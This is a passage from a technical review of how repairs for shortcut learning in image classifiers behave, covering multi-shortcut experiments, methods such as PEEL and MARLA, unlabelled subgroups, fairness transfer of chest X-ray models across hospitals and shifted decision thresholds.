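To test the theory on photographs, Alavi added a second shortcut to Waterbirds, a semi-transparent watermark that matched the class in 90% of the training images. Editing the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds where only the watermark was misleading. Editing the watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with edited backgrounds, to 85.8% with edited watermarks and to 98.2% with both edited.

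The losses were much larger when the relevant feature was harder to learn. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the class 95% of the time. Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on typical images and 0% on the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised accuracy on the worst group to 70.9%. But covering a shortcut that helped the network on a group, while leaving another that misled it, lowered accuracy on that group by 32.7 points on average.

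One prediction was that covering another shortcut would not change accuracy in groups whose only misleading shortcuts were already covered, but accuracy in those groups fell by 8.5 points. The network was only about 73% accurate using the animal alone, so the remaining shortcuts had been helping it classify some pictures in which it could not recognise the animal. Removing a shortcut can therefore lower accuracy even where no other shortcut misleads the model.

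When the repair covered four of eight shortcuts, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on groups where only the uncovered shortcuts were misleading. Of the 15 such groups, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. There was no sign that learning to ignore four shortcuts helped the networks ignore the others.

This experiment also exposed a weakness in a common test for shortcuts, which changes one feature and counts how many predictions flip. With eight shortcuts, changing one usually didn't flip the prediction because the other seven still supported it, and the test found no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring the change in the class score instead found all eight. A team that retests a repaired model should therefore record scores as well as predictions.

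### Repairing several shortcuts at once

Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble, which had the best results in the UrbanCars table, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, such as swapped backgrounds or objects. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the layers accordingly. The method doesn't need a shortcut label for each image, but someone must already know which kinds of shortcut to edit.

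Alavi's method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), tests a list of possible edits instead:

1. Apply each edit, such as a new background, and measure how much it changes the model's class scores compared with harmless edits, such as a slight crop.
2. Have someone check a sample of the edited images, and reject any kind of edit that too often changes the true class.
3. Retrain on images with the remaining edits, and repeat until no edit has an unusually large effect.

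A version called MD-PEEL gets its list by comparing images the model finds difficult with images it classifies confidently. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds with watermark | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 66.5% | 20.0% |
| **Just Train Twice** | 83.1% | 71.2% |
| **Group DRO** | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| **Deep Feature Reweighting** | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| **MD-PEEL, generated edits** | 78.9% | 72.0% |
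| **MD-PEEL, exact edits** | 98.0% | 94.1% |

Exact edits were possible because both datasets consist of separate pieces pasted together, and the program only had to choose from edits that Alavi had supplied. Real photographs need generated edits, which worked much worse. In the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the generated background edits that passed inspection had changed the type of background. The results with generated edits are probably the better guide to what would happen with chest X-rays.

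Bad edits are especially harmful when other shortcuts remain. Alavi trained networks on Waterbirds images with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. When the edits were meant to change only the background, replacing the bird in 5% of the images without changing the label lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The watermark still matched most of the wrong labels, so the network could fit them by relying on it more. When the edits covered both shortcuts, twice as many bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 98.2% to 85.9%.

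Other approaches look for several spurious features without naming them. Le and colleagues examined a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Among people without blond hair, its activations clustered by age and the presence of a beard, although it had not been trained on either label. Their method keeps the subset of weights that best breaks up such clusters, and they report that it reduced the influence of several spurious attributes. CelebA's usual worst-group score could not have measured this reduction because it covers only gender.

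*MiMu* (2025), which presents a repair for transformers, suggests that combining a strong shortcut with a weak one can make a model rely less on the strong one, but it leaves open what effect such interactions have.

### Subgroups that nobody listed

A retest can cover only the subgroups that someone has labelled. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined the effect on other subgroups by giving each repair method labels for one attribute, then testing it on groups defined by additional attributes as well. For chest X-rays from CheXpert, they chose the settings using race labels and tested on every combination of race and gender. For CivilComments, they used comments that mention one identity and tested on all the identities.

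Their own method, MARLA, corrects a trained network's class scores. It gives more weight to held-out examples on which the network assigned the correct label a low probability. It then finds the main directions in which these examples' activations vary, and learns a correction that can use only those directions. The table gives the worst-group accuracy over all the groups, including those without labels:

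| Method | CheXpert, race known | CivilComments, "Black" known |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 41.7% | 48.0% |
| **Just Train Twice** | 58.7% | 57.8% |
| **Deep Feature Reweighting** | 63.9% | 66.5% |
| **Group DRO** | 69.6% | 66.7% |
| **MARLA** | 73.4% | 66.1% |

Here the repairs clearly helped beyond the attribute used for tuning, but on CheXpert the reason may have little to do with race or gender. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes, without any group labels, reached 74.6%. The ordinary network probably didn't predict the rarer class often enough in any group, so any repair that corrected this would help every group. Average accuracy fell from 88.6% to between 72% and 85% with the repairs in the table, which also suggests that they reduced one kind of error but increased another.

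Gourabathina and colleagues tuned 15 repairs on age and tested them on combinations of age and sex in GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart conditions. Thirteen had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, which scored 91.1%. MARLA scored 92.6%, but with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Ordinary training already did well on these patients, so the repairs had little room to improve on it.

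The choice of settings accounts for part of the damage. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, scored 92.3% when the team tuned it without group labels, but 52.3% when they tuned it on age. Its average accuracy also fell from 94.5% to 77.1%, so the harm extended beyond a few groups. Just Train Twice improved from 67.2% to 86.4% with the age labels. Labels for one attribute can therefore help one method and hurt another on the same dataset.

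#### Why leaving out a group can hurt it

Suppose two groups are equally common, and the model with the lowest possible average loss has a loss of 0.2 on group A and 0.4 on group B, for an average of 0.3. If we specify only group A to Group DRO and it finds a model with a loss of 0.1 on that group, the new model's loss on group B must be at least 0.5. Otherwise its average would be below 0.3, the lowest possible.

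Gourabathina and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of groups. For at least one group, leaving it out of Group DRO means that either the ordinary model is already a best solution for the remaining groups, or some best solution has a higher loss on the omitted group than the ordinary model does.

The proof doesn't show that every omitted group suffers. It also compares the best possible models for the whole population. Real training uses limited data and may end with a model that a repair can improve everywhere. The CheXpert results may be an example, at least for worst-group accuracy.

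### Moving a repaired model to another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive test of repairs at new sites in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston, using six training methods, including Group DRO. The models' task was to detect a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart, or the absence of any abnormality. The team tested them on a combination of five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

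For the three diseases, they measured the gap between demographic groups in the share of sick patients that a model missed. For "no abnormality", they compared how often a model called sick patients healthy in each group. At the original hospital, models trained the ordinary way had a gap of about 20 percentage points in missed cases of enlarged hearts between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several repairs closed this gap while keeping the overall AUC about the same.

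These gains did not reliably carry over outside Boston. For each of the 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute, Yang and colleagues checked whether models with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere. When the task was detecting fluid around the lung and the attribute was age, they almost always did, with a correlation of 0.98. When the task was detecting collapsed lungs and the attribute was the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were positive but below 0.5.

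The other eight combinations had a correlation of at least 0.5, so local repairs can be useful elsewhere. But a hospital can't tell from its own results whether fairness will carry over. Overall AUC doesn't help predict this either, because it carried over well in every combination, even where fairness did not.

#### Where the new gap comes from

Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into two parts:

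new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

In one case, a model trained in California to recognise X-rays with no abnormality wrongly called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 percentage points higher than in California for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points. A repair in California could not have reduced this gap, because it appeared only in Boston. The hospital in Boston would have to find out what had changed for women.

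This also explains a result from heart scans. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tested models that outline parts of the heart in magnetic resonance images. Oversampling one group narrowed the performance gap between groups on data from the original source but not on external data, where the unrepaired model showed no significant gap. Cropping the images to the heart was more useful because it improved the external results for both groups. Earlier work had traced most of the difference between ethnic groups to parts of the image outside the heart. Cropping therefore removed the likely cause, while oversampling only changed how often each group appeared in the training data.

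#### Choosing a model for an unfamiliar site

When Yang and colleagues chose models using only data from the original hospital, those whose activations contained the least information about the demographic attribute had smaller gaps elsewhere than those with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This result is an average over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. The best training method penalises a network if a second network can predict the attribute from the first network's activations.

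This result is encouraging for repairs that remove concepts from activations, although it concerns demographic attributes rather than objects such as drains. The 42 combinations share datasets and models, so they provide less evidence than 42 independent tests would. Some demographic attributes are also medically relevant, as sex is to the risk of breast cancer.

Training on data from several hospitals can help with new sites, but it can also create a shortcut if the share of sick patients differs between the hospitals. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* warns that larger datasets do not necessarily prevent this. Repairs that rely on a person can also have problems at new sites, as with the bottleneck models in which noisy images spoiled correct concept values.

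### Telling a shifted threshold from a real change

A model can also seem to fail at a new hospital because its decision threshold no longer fits. Suppose a detector's scores average 0 for patients without a collapsed lung and 2 for patients with one, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1, the detector detects 84% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 84% of other patients.

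If a new scanner adds 0.7 to every score, the detector catches 96% of the collapses but clears only 62% of the others. Its AUC is still 0.92, because the patients are still ranked in the same order. Raising the threshold to 1.7 restores the original performance without retraining.

Published results show a similar pattern. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity at new sites, while their sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. A shifted threshold could produce this pattern, although the models may also have become worse at ranking patients.

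Thresholds complicate the results of Yang and colleagues too. For each dataset, they chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. This threshold depends on how common the disease is, and collapsed lungs appeared in 3.4% of the Boston images but 28.4% of those in another collection. Some of the changes in the gaps may therefore come from the thresholds. Comparing the AUC of each demographic group at both sites would help to separate these changes from the rest.

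The same reasoning applies to any repair. Each explanation for a change beyond the target predicts a different result, and a team can test for it:

| Explanation | Typical result | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared cause** | Related subgroups improve too | Editing the targeted concept changes the scores less than before in all of these subgroups |
| **Substitute shortcut** | A group in which another feature is misleading gets worse | Editing that other feature changes the scores more than before |
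| **Lost support** | The same group gets worse | Editing the other feature changes the scores as much as before, but the targeted concept no longer offsets it |
| **Shifted threshold** | One class improves and another gets worse | AUC is unchanged, and the original model with a new threshold makes about the same errors |
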